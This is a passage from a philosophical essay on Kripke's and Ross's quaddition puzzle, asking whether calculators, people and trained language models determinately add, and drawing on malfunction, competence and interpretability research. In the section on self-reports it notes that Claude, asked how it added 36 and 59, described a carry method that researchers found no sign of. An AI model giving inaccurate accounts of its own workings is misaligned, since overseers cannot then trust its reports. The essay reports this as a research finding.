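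Feser replies that this misses Ross's point. Modus ponens may well be valid whatever anyone thinks, but Ross is asking whether anyone's reasoning is ever an example of modus ponens rather than of an invalid pattern that has matched it so far. If nothing settles this, the valid forms exist but nobody can be said to use them.

Feser is right that Dillard's first point protects the validity of arguments in the abstract but does not connect anyone's thinking to them. But in his earlier paper, Feser also concludes that nobody could have a good reason to believe anything without determinate thoughts. That conclusion needs the further premise that only reasoning with a determinately valid form gives us good reasons. Yet a shopper has good reason to trust the total on her calculator, although Ross says that the calculator never adds. Ross can answer that she reads the display as one definite number,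 and so relies on a determinate thought of her own. That answer brings us back to step 3.

Dillard meant his second point to supply the missing connection. He borrowed from Quine the idea of a "bizarreness reaction", such as a blank stare or a roll of the eyes. He wrote that we can say people assert, mean and understand things "in the minimal sense" as long as what they say does not provoke such reactions. This is close to Kripke's test, since an answer of 5 to 68 + 57 would provoke many of them.

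Feser objects that other people's reactions are a poor guide to logic. Beginners find it very odd to argue that the sky must be blue because either it is blue or 2 + 2 = 5, and 2 + 2 is not 5. Yet the argument is valid. Many people will accept the argument that it must be raining because rain always wets the streets and the streets are wet. That argument is invalid, since a burst pipe would also wet the streets, and Feser says it would stay invalid even if every logician accepted it.

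These examples show that an argument's validity does not depend on whether it puzzles people. But in the passage Feser quotes, Dillard was proposing a test for whether people mean and understand things, not for whether they reason well. A student who finds the argument about the sky odd may understand every word of it. The imagined agreement among logicians is a bigger problem for Dillard. If they all came to accept the argument about the rain, they might all be making a mistake, or they might have begun to mean something different by "if". We could not tell which had happened by checking only whether they puzzle one another.

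Feser also objects that a nod or a stare needs interpreting as much as a word does. If the sceptic can ask what Tom means by "plus", he can also ask what the teacher means by her frown. This objection defeats anyone who claims that such reactions are the fact that settles what Tom means. Defenders of the sceptical solution don't claim this, because they have already conceded that there is no such fact.

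The sceptic is harder to answer when she states her own test, because he can ask what she means by "agree". Perhaps she means "quagree", where two people quagree if they give the same answers to sums with numbers below a billion, whatever they say about larger ones. If she needs a fact to rule this out, she has to give up the sceptical solution and look for a straight one. Feser thinks that only an immaterial thought could be such a fact, but this objection doesn't require the fact to be immaterial.

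## Whether finite evidence limits what we know or what is so

Ross says that a calculator never adds. This is a claim about the calculator, not about the people watching it, so the quaddition puzzle supports it only if the puzzle would remain even if we knew every fact. If the puzzle shows only that observers can't tell which function the calculator computes, the calculator may still be adding.

Dillard made this complaint in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), where he said he thought Ross had shown, at most, that the physical evidence underdetermines which function a thinker is using. Feser replied that Ross and Kripke were talking about facts, not evidence. This is certainly true of Kripke. In a passage that *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* reproduces, he writes that his challenge "is not really an epistemological one". He says that nothing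 in his past behaviour or mental history, "not even what an omniscient God would know", could establish whether he meant plus or quus.

Suppose you order a bag of fruit by telephone without saying how many oranges you want. The bag that arrives contains a definite number of oranges, which an omniscient God would know even if nobody had counted them. But even God could not find that number in your order, because you never specified one. Ross needs calculators to be like the order, so that there is no fact about which function they compute, rather than a fact that our finite evidence fails to reveal.

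### Outputs that nobody has tested

Oerter took up the question on 26 November 2013, three weeks after he gave up the Hilda example. He wrote that when somebody claims one set of facts fails to determine another, we need to know which facts belong to each set. He took Ross to be asking about the outputs a machine will give in future and those it would have given to inputs nobody entered. Ross's text supports this reading, because Ross says two functions may diverge only in what a machine would have done.

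That leaves the facts that are supposed to do the determining. Oerter tried three readings of "the physical facts":

| The physical facts are | Do they fix the untested outputs? |
|---|---|
| All the physical facts about the machine | Yes, in a deterministic world |
| The physical facts that people know at a given time | No, because people don't know enough |
| All the physical facts that people can know | Yes, if "can" means in principle. No, if it means in practice, and again because people don't know enough |

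In a deterministic world, the state of things at one time and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Even if nobody in that world has ever entered 68 + 57 on a certain calculator, the condition of its circuits and the laws of nature settle what it would display if somebody did. Ross wrote that a machine's process could be fully determinate only if every output of the function actually occurred. Oerter replied that a sufficiently detailed description of the machine fixes the outputs that never occur as well as those that do.

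He thought Ross's argument was appealing because it moves unnoticed from some of the physical facts to all of them. Many functions fit any partial description of a machine, but we can always ask for a fuller description, and it doesn't follow that many functions fit the complete one.

Oerter set quantum physics aside. If some outputs were partly random, the physical facts would fix only their probabilities, but this would not help Ross's defenders. As Feser warned, the dispute isn't about whether causes fix their effects. Feser can therefore accept that physics fixes every output of every machine and still deny that it fixes which function any machine computes. Oerter saw that he had not answered this point, and ended his post by saying he would have to deal with it another time.

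Oerter's reply therefore works against Ross's own wording. There is a fact about what a machine would have displayed, whether or not anyone can discover it. The harder question is whether all the outputs together determine which function the machine computes.

### When 200 + 100 makes 44

A small example separates the two questions. Suppose an electronic adder handles numbers of eight binary digits, from 0 to 255, and drops any ninth digit. Someone enters 200 and 100:

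| | Binary | Ordinary numeral |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 1100 1000 | 200 |
| Second number | 0110 0100 | 100 |
| Full sum | 1 0010 1100 | 300 |
| Answer displayed | 0010 1100 | 44 |

The missing digit was worth 256, and 300 − 256 = 44. Anyone who knows the circuit can predict this answer.

We could call it failed addition, since the sum is 300, or a correct answer in addition modulo 256, where the numbers start again from 0 after 255, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. A commenter on Feser's post about Kripke and computers found it amusing that anyone who inspected a typical computer would conclude that it doesn't add. If you keep adding 1 on such a machine, you may come back to the number you started with.

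We can test this adder completely, because it accepts only 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of numbers. At one pair a second, the test would take about 18 hours. The adder's answers agree with addition for 32,896 pairs and disagree for the other 32,640, but they agree with addition modulo 256 for every pair. Even after testing every pair, we may still wonder whether 44 was a mistake.

Suppose a shop installs the adder in a till. A customer who buys a coat for $200 and shoes for $100 is charged $44, so the owner sends the till back. Now suppose an engineer uses an identical adder to track a pointer on a dial with 256 positions, numbered from 0. When the pointer moves forward 100 places from position 200, it stops at 44. Both adders give the same answer, but it is wrong for the customer's bill and right for the dial.

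Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, separates what a device computes from what it should compute. On his account, the device's physical make-up determines what it computes, including what it would do with inputs it never receives. Something outside the device determines what it should compute, such as a designer's intentions, an evolutionary history or the device's role in a larger system. The adder in the till would be computing addition modulo 256 when it should have been computing sums up to the price of a coat and shoes. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, denies that miscomputation is a special kind of error and recognises only hardware problems and programming errors. Since the adder's hardware works properly, a follower of Dewhurst would presumably blame whoever chose it for the till.

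Tucker's view partly supports Oerter. If a device's structure fixes what it computes, then at least one physical process carries out one function and not others. The example is also a problem for anyone who relies on quaddition, because addition modulo 256, restricted to the numbers the adder accepts, has only 65,536 entries. A rival function would have to differ from it on at least one entry, and we have checked them all. Ross could define a rival that diverges after a certain date, as he did with his threshold in years, but Oerter would answer that the physical facts also fix what the adder will do after that date.

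But Tucker describes patterns of digits, and a pattern of voltages could stand for different numbers, as Ann and Ben's circuit showed. His account also makes the adder's function finite. It doesn't explain how a physical thing could carry out addition, which has an answer for 200 + 100 that this adder can't display. To say that the adder *tried* to add and got 200 + 100 wrong, we need something besides its outputs.

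### Machines that break down

Suppose the wire for the fours digit of the answer now breaks and always reads 0, so the adder gives 40 for 200 + 100. Oerter's method handles this easily, because we could predict the 40 from a sufficiently detailed description of the adder, which would include the weak wire. He accepted that a computer with a failing part would be executing something more like quaddition than addition.

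Defining a machine's function as whatever fits all its outputs, including those it gives after a wire has snapped, removes the indeterminacy, but it also means that no machine ever gives a wrong output. Most people would want to say that the adder used to work and is now broken.

Kripke discussed the natural reply that the right answers are those the adder would give if nothing went wrong with it. He did so in a long footnote to his book and in a 1984 lecture in Austria, which is the main source for *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016). His target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a computer program and that many different physical systems could have them. He argued that "malfunctioning" does not name a physical property. A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and about four centuries ago physics stopped describing things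 in terms of what they are supposed to do.

According to Burgess, we can say in physical terms only that a machine is malfunctioning *if we consider it as running a certain program*. Our adder is broken if we consider it as running the program for addition modulo 256, but it works perfectly if we consider it as running a program that calls for a 0 in the fours place, and an engineer who mended the wire would then be damaging it. So we already have to know which program a machine is running before we can use the idea of a malfunction to find out.

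We seldom notice this, because people made the machines we use and can tell us what they were for. Kripke asks us to imagine a machine that fell from the sky. Nobody could then ask a designer whether a jammed gear was a fault.

Dillard had offered logic gates as a counterexample to Ross. An AND gate gives a 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives a 1 when at least one of them is. He thought the two gates differed physically in a perfectly definite way. Feser, following Kripke, answered that a circuit that behaves like an OR gate might be a malfunctioning AND gate, and that its physical properties alone don't determine which it is.

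Feser also compared the critics of Ross to someone who hears a geometry teacher say that there are no perfect circles in the material world, and replies that there may be one for which we lack evidence. The teacher is indeed not complaining about a shortage of evidence. We know what is wrong with a drawn circle, because its line has width and wobbles. By contrast, before its wire broke, the eight-bit adder matched addition modulo 256 exactly for every pair it could accept. Feser can still fairly say that no real machine matches a function forever, and that somebody has to decide which of its failures to overlook.

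Kripke's argument shows that the word "malfunction" has no role in physics, but it doesn't follow that there is never a fact about whether something has malfunctioned. The word "forgery" has no role in physics either, yet there is a fact about whether a banknote is forged, which depends on where it was printed and by whom. Whether a machine is broken may likewise depend partly on its history.

### Finite memories and finite lives

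Everything in the last two examples could happen to a person, who has a limited memory, makes mistakes and eventually dies.

Plough's *Computers Can't Do Math* (2024) treats finite memory as a reason to deny that computers add at all. One common format for storing numbers, the 32-bit float, cannot represent 16,777,217. When a computer that uses only this format adds 1 to 16,777,216, it returns either 16,777,216 or 16,777,218. The essay concludes that such a computer also cannot rule out a missing whole number between 5 and 6. That doesn't follow, because the format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216.

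Finite memory is also less of an obstacle to adding than it seems. According to Burgess, Kripke spent a good part of his lecture on finite automata, devices with a fixed amount of storage, and explained why they can add but can't multiply. To add two numbers, a device can take their digits in pairs from the right, as children do, and remember only whether to carry a one. This is enough for numbers of any length, as long as something else supplies the digits and stores the answer. Multiplication requires remembering more as the numbers get longer.

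Plough considers the objection that people have limited memories too, and replies that children stop asking how high someone can count at about six or seven, when they realise that numbers have no end. That may be a real difference between a child and a calculator, but it is a difference in understanding, and gaining that understanding does not enlarge the child's memory. Finite memory would therefore count against the child as well, so the essay needs another reason to deny that computers add.

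Kripke raised the same difficulty about people's dispositions. Suppose someone proposes that Hilda means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to answer with the sum. If she read one digit a second without sleeping, a number with three billion digits would take her 95 years. She would die before finishing the question, so she has no disposition to answer it correctly. We can define a version of quaddition that differs from addition only for numbers that long, and Hilda's dispositions will fit both. This holds even if an omniscient physicist knows every answer she would ever give.

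Errors raise a second problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is systematically disposed to answer 28 to 19 + 19 because she doesn't carry. Her dispositions fit addition without carrying, and if they fix what she means, then 28 is the right answer for her, just as 40 was the right answer for the adder with the broken wire.

One reply is to consider what people would say under better conditions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that a fragile glass has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri, even though we can't get it there before it decays. Perhaps Hilda has a similar disposition to give the sum of numbers too long for her to read in her lifetime.

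Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls such numbers "inaccessible" and rejects the comparison between Hilda and the glass. The glass could break on Alpha Centauri without first changing in any way, whereas Hilda might need a brain the size of the universe to work with inaccessible numbers. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows that she now has the potential to be a world champion.

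Adding doesn't need an enormous brain, though, for the reason Kripke gave about finite automata. Hilda could use the method she already has, two digits at a time, if she had enough paper and didn't die. The problem with Blackburn's suggestion is instead that somebody has to choose what to change. We imagine Hilda without death, boredom or slips of the pen, but keep her habit of carrying the one, because we take her to be adding. A sceptic could keep different features fixed and arrive at a different function, just as he could with the broken adder.

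The philosopher Jared Warren tries to make the choice without assuming what she means. He counts only the answers she gives in normal situations, when she isn't drunk or exhausted and nothing else is interfering with her thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics reply that a clear-headed person who gives the sum might still mean some variant of quaddition and be answering wrongly every time. To meet this objection, Warren's description of a normal situation would have to exclude every possible rival by itself, and perhaps no account of anything could do that.

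The American philosopher David Lewis instead held that some properties are more natural than others, independently of what people think, and that our words refer to the most natural thing that fits our use of them. Quadding, he wrote, "is worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an "or" that the definition of addition doesn't. Burgess compares the idea to cutting a diamond, where the jeweller taps at only one spot but the crystal splits along a plane that was already there. Burgess admits that he can respond to such suggestions only with an incredulous stare.

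If Lewis is right, there can be a fact about which function Hilda means even though her dispositions don't single one out. But the same reasoning would apply to a calculator, and the eight-bit adder shows that it might be hard to use. Addition modulo 256 is a simple function that fits all the adder's answers, while ordinary addition is perhaps simpler but fits only about half of them. Lewis's principle would need to specify how much fit to give up for how much naturalness.

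### Soames on two senses of "determine"

Even if nobody can say which physical fact makes Hilda an adder, there may be one. The philosopher Scott Soames used this possibility against Kripke, in an argument that Boghossian sets out. Kripke's sceptic relies on two claims: that facts of other kinds do not determine what someone means, and that meaning is not a primitive fact, which is a fact that no others determine. If both are true, there is no room left for facts about meaning. Soames replied that "determine" has two senses:

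| What "determine" means | Do other facts fail to determine meaning? | Is it wrong to call meaning primitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knew the other facts could work out the meaning by reasoning alone | Kripke gives good grounds for thinking so | Kripke gives no good reason to think so |
| The other facts could not have been the same while the meaning was different | Kripke gives no good reason to think so | This is plausible |

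Neither row gives the sceptic both of the claims he needs. *Dispositionalism and Meaning Skepticism* (2001) notes that Soames found the same confusion in Quine's argument that there are no facts about meaning.

Water illustrates the difference between what is so and what we know. The molecules in a glass determine whether it contains water, since a glass with exactly those molecules could not have contained something else. But people used the word "water" for centuries without being able to work out by reflection that it was H₂O. Similarly, the facts about Hilda's brain, history and surroundings may determine that she is adding, although we could never reach that conclusion by reasoning from those facts.

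This also bears on Kripke's omniscient God. If there is a fact that Hilda is adding, God knows it. If he would not find it among the facts about her behaviour and mental images, then it isn't one of those facts and can't be deduced from them, but it could still exist.

Boghossian agrees that Kripke failed to draw the distinction, but thinks a good argument for a weaker conclusion remains. He argues that if natural facts alone determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. Part of his case is against people who say that meaning addition simply *is* a disposition, in the way that water is H₂O. If I mean addition by "plus", that helps explain why I am disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57. Nothing can explain itself, so meaning addition can't be the same as having that disposition.

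That leaves the more cautious view that dispositions and other natural facts fix what we mean without being identical to it. Boghossian argues against this view by appealing to inaccessible numbers. To him, all the natural facts about Hilda seem to fit addition and its distant rivals equally well.

A defender of Soames will say that "I can see nothing that favours addition" is again a remark about what somebody can see. She can add that it is hard to believe that two women could match atom for atom, with the same past and surroundings, while one adds and the other quadds. Ross need not accept this, because he thinks an exact copy of Hilda's body would not be adding unless it also had an immaterial aspect. But then he can't use the indeterminacy of physical things as a neutral starting point. He has to show that the physical facts fail to settle the function in Soames's second sense, and the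 quaddition example alone shows this only in the first.

### Dividing cells

Dillard used schmitosis, his imaginary rival to ordinary cell division, to draw the same distinction between knowledge and fact. Perhaps nobody could deduce from lower-level physical facts that a cell is undergoing mitosis, but that could still be a physical fact. So there might also be a physical fact that someone is adding, even if nobody can deduce it from the state of her brain.

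Feser rejected the comparison because cell division has no meaning, but he was willing to accept Dillard's claim about cells themselves, at least for the sake of argument. Aristotelians believe that a tree has powers its parts don't explain, yet they regard the tree as wholly material. So Ross's argument that thoughts are immaterial was not based on our inability to reduce them to something simpler.

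Feser is right that the example is too easy if we ask only what a cell will do at its next division, because the answer is an output, like the adder's 44. But biologists also say that some divisions go wrong, for example when a new cell ends up with an extra chromosome. They don't conclude that the cell was correctly carrying out some other process. So it seems that what happens in a wholly physical thing can differ from what should have happened, and that this doesn't depend on anything having a meaning.

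This isn't yet a physical account of adding. A sceptic can ask what makes the extra chromosome an error, and a biologist who answers by pointing to what cell division evolved to do will face the objections to Millikan's account. Feser reports the philosopher Jeff Buechner's objection that for any program natural selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value. But if that objection works, it should work equally well against the idea of faulty cell division, and few people would say that no cell has ever divided wrongly.

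### If Hilda is wholly physical

Ross's defenders still have to show that no physical fact of any kind, including facts about history and surroundings, makes one function the right one for a physical thing. Feser tries to show this in his reply to Leftow by treating the brain and its surroundings as one large machine. His argument relies on Kripke's claim that nothing physical distinguishes a malfunction from correct working, so it is only as strong as that claim.

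Their opponents can say which physical facts make 44 a wrong answer in the till and 28 a wrong answer to 19 + 19. Or they can agree with Wein that the outputs are all there is to know, and that it doesn't matter which function we name. If they agree with Wein, they have to say the same about a child who forgets to carry, and explain why her teacher is still right to correct her.

Whichever option they choose applies to people as much as to machines. Suppose Hilda is only a living body. Physics then fixes what she will write for any sum we give her, as it does for the adder, and she too gives only finitely many answers, some of them wrong. If this prevents the adder from having a definite function, it prevents her from having one too. If her history or surroundings can supply what her outputs lack, a calculator's might do the same.

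In one respect a person would be even worse off than a calculator, because we can ask a calculator's makers what it was supposed to do. Burgess points out that no human designed the brain, and that even if a god did, we would also need the god to have told us what it was for. Feser thinks that this would not help either, because the meaning of our thoughts would then belong to God rather than to us, just as the meaning of a written sentence belongs to its writer rather than to the ink.

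## What mechanisms and mistakes show about the rule being followed

We can ask a calculator's makers what it is for, and we can also open it and see how it works. As Oerter noted, nobody can yet do this with Hilda's brain. So someone who is sure that Hilda adds but doubts that the calculator does is more confident about the one whose workings they understand less.

Alex Popescu, a reader commenting on Goff's post *Can Calculators Add?*, thought that such evidence removes the doubt about calculators. Engineers believe that a calculator adds because they understand its mechanism as well as having watched the numbers on its screen. Popescu argued that anyone who understands the mechanism can see that the calculator isn't quadding.

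### What a circuit diagram adds to a list of answers

A calculator that accepts whole numbers of up to eight digits can be given 100 million different numbers, which make 10^16 pairs. Testing them all at a million pairs a second would take more than 300 years. A tester who kept to everyday sums would never discover a quaddition threshold of 57 million.

Suppose an engineer opens the calculator and finds that it adds as children do on paper, one column at a time from the right. The same unit handles every column. It takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so it has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs. If she checks all 200 and confirms that each carry reaches the next column, she knows what the calculator will do with all 10^16 pairs.

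A calculator that quadded with a threshold of 57 million would need an extra part to compare each number with 57 million and replace the answer with 5 whenever either number was that large. If the engineer looks for such a part and finds none, she can reject this version of quaddition without entering any large numbers. A thousand correct sums were equally likely whether the calculator added or quadded, but finding no such part is much more likely if it adds.

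This works only for numbers that the calculator accepts. Wein put his threshold above every number that the calculator can represent, so his version of quaddition requires no extra part. Popescu would reply that we should also count what the calculator would do in circumstances that never arise. But this calculator would have to be rebuilt to accept a nine-digit number.

Perhaps we should ask how an engineer would extend the calculator to nine digits. The obvious way is to add another copy of the unit that handles the other eight columns, and the calculator would then give the sums of nine-digit numbers. To get Wein's function instead, the engineer would have to design a new part. This is a good reason to describe the calculator's method as a method for adding. A sceptic can still ask why the calculator's function should depend on which extension engineers find obvious, and the circuit diagram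 doesn't settle that.

### The half adder

In a much smaller circuit, a rival to addition remains possible even when we know everything about the circuit and have tested every input. A half adder adds two binary digits. It has two input wires and two output wires, each at either a high or a low voltage. The carry wire is high only when both inputs are high, as in an AND gate. The sum wire is high when exactly one input is high, as in an XOR ("exclusive or") gate.

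Engineers usually count high as 1 and low as 0. The last column of this table shows what happens if we swap the two throughout:

| Inputs | Carry wire | Sum wire | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 3 |
| low, high | low | high | 0 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 0 give 2 |
| high, low | low | high | 1 and 0 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 2 |
| high, high | high | low | 1 and 1 give 2 | 0 and 0 give 1 |

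The same circuit computes a + b under the usual code and a + b + 1 under the swapped code. Swapping the code turns each digit d into 1 − d and an output of N into 3 − N. Someone who enters a and b in the swapped code is therefore entering 1 − a and 1 − b in the usual one. In the usual code, the circuit outputs their sum, 2 − a − b, which she reads as 3 − (2 − a − b), or a + b + 1.

Ann and Ben's four-digit adder behaved the same way, but in the half adder we can also see what happens to the individual gates. With the new code, the AND gate gives a 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it has become an OR gate. Feser said that an apparent OR gate might be a malfunctioning AND gate, but this gate works perfectly and is an AND gate under the old code and an OR gate under the new one.

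Philosophers disagree about whether a device's physical structure settles what it computes. Oron Shagrir, who thinks it doesn't, describes a device with two inputs. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 volts if both inputs are below 2.5, and somewhere in between otherwise. The device is an AND gate if we count only voltages above 5 as a 1, and an OR gate if we count anything above 2.5 as a 1. Shagrir concludes that we need to know what the device's states represent before we can say which of these computations it performs.

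Dimitri Coelho Mollo thinks we can say what a device computes without appealing to representation. He defends a mechanistic view on which what a device computes depends on its structure and on what it is for in the system that contains it. If the next component responds only to voltages above 5, we have a reason to treat 5 volts as the threshold and call Shagrir's device an AND gate.

The same reasoning doesn't determine which code applies to the half adder, because both codes put the boundary between high and low voltage in the same place. A defender of the mechanistic view can say that the choice is unimportant, since "AND" and "OR" are two labels for one pattern of voltages. That seems right about the gate, but a + b and a + b + 1 are different functions of numbers, and the argument about Hilda concerns numbers. On the mechanistic view, the half adder has a definite pattern of behaviour,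 but something else, such as the users who give it a derived function, must connect that pattern with numbers.

Neurons raise the same question. A neuron that fires only when two of its neighbours both fire is an AND gate if firing counts as 1, and an OR gate if not firing counts as 1. We could not work out which code to use from a complete wiring diagram of Hilda's brain. We could interpret the neurons by their effects, and decide that a certain pattern stands for five because it makes her say "five". But the same method works for the calculator, where certain voltages make a 5 appear on the display.

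### How trained networks add

Engineers don't design the adding circuit in a language model, so researchers have to look for one after training. In 2023 researchers found that very small networks trained on addition modulo a fixed number represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar method in three general-purpose language models. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

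The models' internal states for numbers lay roughly on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. We can picture it as a set of dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions, plus a straight scale for the number's size. To add 36 and 59, the model in effect turns each dial 36 places and then 59 more. The ten-position dial stops at 5 and the hundred-position dial at 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark interfered with this structure to check that the models used it. Replacing a number's internal state with a reconstruction based only on the helix preserved most of the information the models used to add. In GPT-J, erasing the helix damaged performance about as much as erasing the number's whole internal state. These experiments are better evidence of a method than any list of answers, because they show how changing one part of the process affects the sum.

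The four dials all return to their starting positions after 100 places, so they read the same for 98 and 198. A network with only these dials would add modulo 100. The straight scale may supply the missing information. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that many of GPT-J's neurons raised and lowered the scores of possible answers in a pattern that repeats every 200, and they suggest that these neurons may separate answers below 100 from those above it.

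Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, and they suspect that Llama3.1-8B uses other methods as well. They also found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes sharply at 100. A sceptic who claims that a method for small numbers might not be the method for larger ones usually has to invent a threshold, but GPT-J has a real one. Its method for two-digit numbers is therefore a poor guide to what it does with longer ones.

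*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Another finds its last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95.

The component for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no plus sign. One was a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a list of sums. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction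 of the computation, even for short prompts.

Other networks use methods closer to those children learn at school. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that carries, sums and individual digits became readable in turn at different depths of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small network trained on multiplication developed an explicit carry when the format left a space before each digit of the answer.

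One model may also use several methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested whether a simple formula could predict how accuracy falls as numbers get longer. The formula failed completely for Google's Gemini Pro, possibly because the model used different procedures for numbers of different lengths. It worked once the instructions forced the model to split each number into digits and follow a set procedure.

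So even one model may add in more than one way. This doesn't show that the model isn't adding, because several methods can compute the same function. Hilda may remember 7 + 5, work out 99 + 36 by subtracting one from 136, and use columns for anything longer.

### What people and models say about their own methods

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens, but they had found no sign of these steps. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add in some other way. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) treats such mismatches as a general problem and examines whether models can learn to describe their internal processes accurately.

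People's accounts of their mental arithmetic are not entirely reliable, so Claude's mistaken explanation may not show that, unlike Hilda, it doesn't really add. But people's accounts can be accurate. In 1987 the psychologist Robert Siegler compared children's explanations of how they did simple additions with how long they took. When children said they had counted up from the larger number, their explanations were good evidence of what they had done, because their times depended on the size of the smaller number, as we would expect from counting that way.

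In 1998 Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, which have a shortcut. Many of the children came to answer too quickly to have done both calculations, but still said they had done both, and reported the shortcut only later. Adults' reports can be unreliable too. Kirk and Ashcraft found in 2001 that how adults said they did simple sums changed with what the instructions led them to expect.

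A child who uses the shortcut and misdescribes it has still solved the problem, so a false explanation doesn't prove that someone wasn't doing arithmetic. The same should hold for Claude. False explanations do, however, limit what we can learn from an oral exam. If Hilda tells us that she carried the one, she shows that she knows the school method, but she may have used another method to get the answer.

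### Oerter's charge about mistakes

Three days before he introduced Hilda, Oerter had accused Ross of a different double standard. In *Ross's Double Standard*, a post of 12 October 2013, he pointed out that people are much less accurate at arithmetic than machines. Ross doesn't count this against people, and says that the ability to add "can be exhibited even by mistakes". But according to Oerter, Ross counts any error by a machine, including one that might happen many years from now, as evidence that the machine doesn't truly add. Oerter replied that if mistakes are evidence against performing a function, they count against people as well as machines.

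Ross is right that a mistake can reveal an ability. When Maya wrote 28 for 19 + 19, her answer was too low by exactly the ten she had forgotten to carry. A child guessing would probably not have come so close or made such an orderly mistake.

Oerter describes Ross's view of machines less fairly. Ross imagines a machine whose outputs stop matching addition after 10^40 years. If the machine is carrying out his rival function, those later outputs will be correct, so Ross isn't predicting an error.

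But Maya's answer of 28 for 19 + 19 is a mistake only if she was adding. It would be the right answer if her function were addition without carrying. So Ross has to assume that she was adding in order to say that her mistake exhibits the ability to add. He won't assume this about a calculator, because he thinks a calculator is wholly physical. That reason has nothing to do with mistakes, so mistakes give him no separate evidence that people add and machines don't. A calculator with a loose carry wire might also display 28, and an engineer could learn as much from its error as the teacher learned from Maya's.

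### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of her language, from her performance, which is what she says. Performance also depends on memory, attention and tiredness, so a speaker can lose her way in a long sentence and still know the grammar of English.

Hilda's competence, likewise, might be a method that gives the sum of any two numbers, while her performance includes the times when the telephone rings and she forgets to carry. A calculator's design differs from its behaviour with a weak battery in much the same way.

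The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because we can make any record of answers fit any competence if we blame enough of the answers on performance. I could say that Hilda is competent in quaddition and has a lapse of attention whenever she answers 125 to 68 + 57. Kripke's argument about breakdowns applies here, since we can't call an answer a lapse until we have decided what the right answer was.

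In practice, though, we can test whether an answer is a lapse. Lapses should be more common in long sums and when the person is tired. They should tend to disappear when she tries the same sum again, and she should recognise them when someone points them out. An answer that comes from a wrong rule should recur under the same conditions. Maya corrected her 28 to 38 as soon as her teacher pointed to the column, whereas Tom had a reason for writing 5 and would have written it again.

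Repeating the same sum is especially useful. If Maya answers 28 on Monday and 38 on Tuesday, no function of the two numbers being added alone fits both answers. The sceptic can invent a function that also depends on the day of the week, but he has to revise it every time she repeats the sum.

These tests don't refute a sceptic who is willing to call every correct answer a lapse. But he would have to suppose that Hilda has the same lapse whenever she is alert and careful, and that it goes away when she is tired. This is logically possible, but we have good reason to reject it as an explanation of her behaviour.

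### Finding a wrong rule in a few answers

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed how much a teacher can learn from wrong answers. One of their examples is a pupil who gave these answers to five additions:

| Sum | Pupil's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 41 + 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 328 + 917 | 1,345 | 1,245 |
| 989 + 52 | 1,141 | 1,041 |
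| 66 + 887 | 1,053 | 953 |
| 216 + 13 | 229 | 229 |

A single fault explains all of the pupil's answers, though he looks careless. He never clears his carry. In 328 + 917, he adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1. He correctly adds the 1 in the next column, where 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, but then adds it again in the last column, where 3 + 9 + 1 = 13. A child might do this if he kept track of carries on his fingers and forgot to fold them down again.

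The same five answers would also fit a different rule, since the pupil might be adding an extra 100 whenever a sum involves both a carry and a number with three or more digits. We can separate the two explanations by asking him to add 1,328 and 1,917. The correct answer is 3,245. An extra 100 would make it 3,345, but a pupil who never cleared his carry would write 4,345, because he would be carrying 2 by the last column.

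For their main study, Brown and Burton wrote a computer program that broke subtraction into small skills and could replace any of them with a faulty version. They compared the program's wrong answers with those of about 1,300 schoolchildren. Many of the children whose work looked careless were following a faulty procedure quite consistently.

Some children, for instance, always subtracted the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever was on top. Others subtracted correctly except when the top digit was 0, when they wrote down the bottom digit. Both faults give 565 for 500 − 65, but on 82 − 47 the first gives 45 and the second gives the correct answer, 35. A teacher who set only problems like 500 − 65 could not tell which fault to correct.

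Brown and Burton identified wrong rules from finite records, but this does not refute the sceptic, because they began with a limited set of candidates, mostly recognisable corruptions of the method taught at school. They had no reason to consider a pupil who never clears his carry with numbers below a billion and answers 5 for larger ones, though the five answers fit that rule too. The diagnosis therefore depends on what we already believe about how children learn, as well as on the answers.

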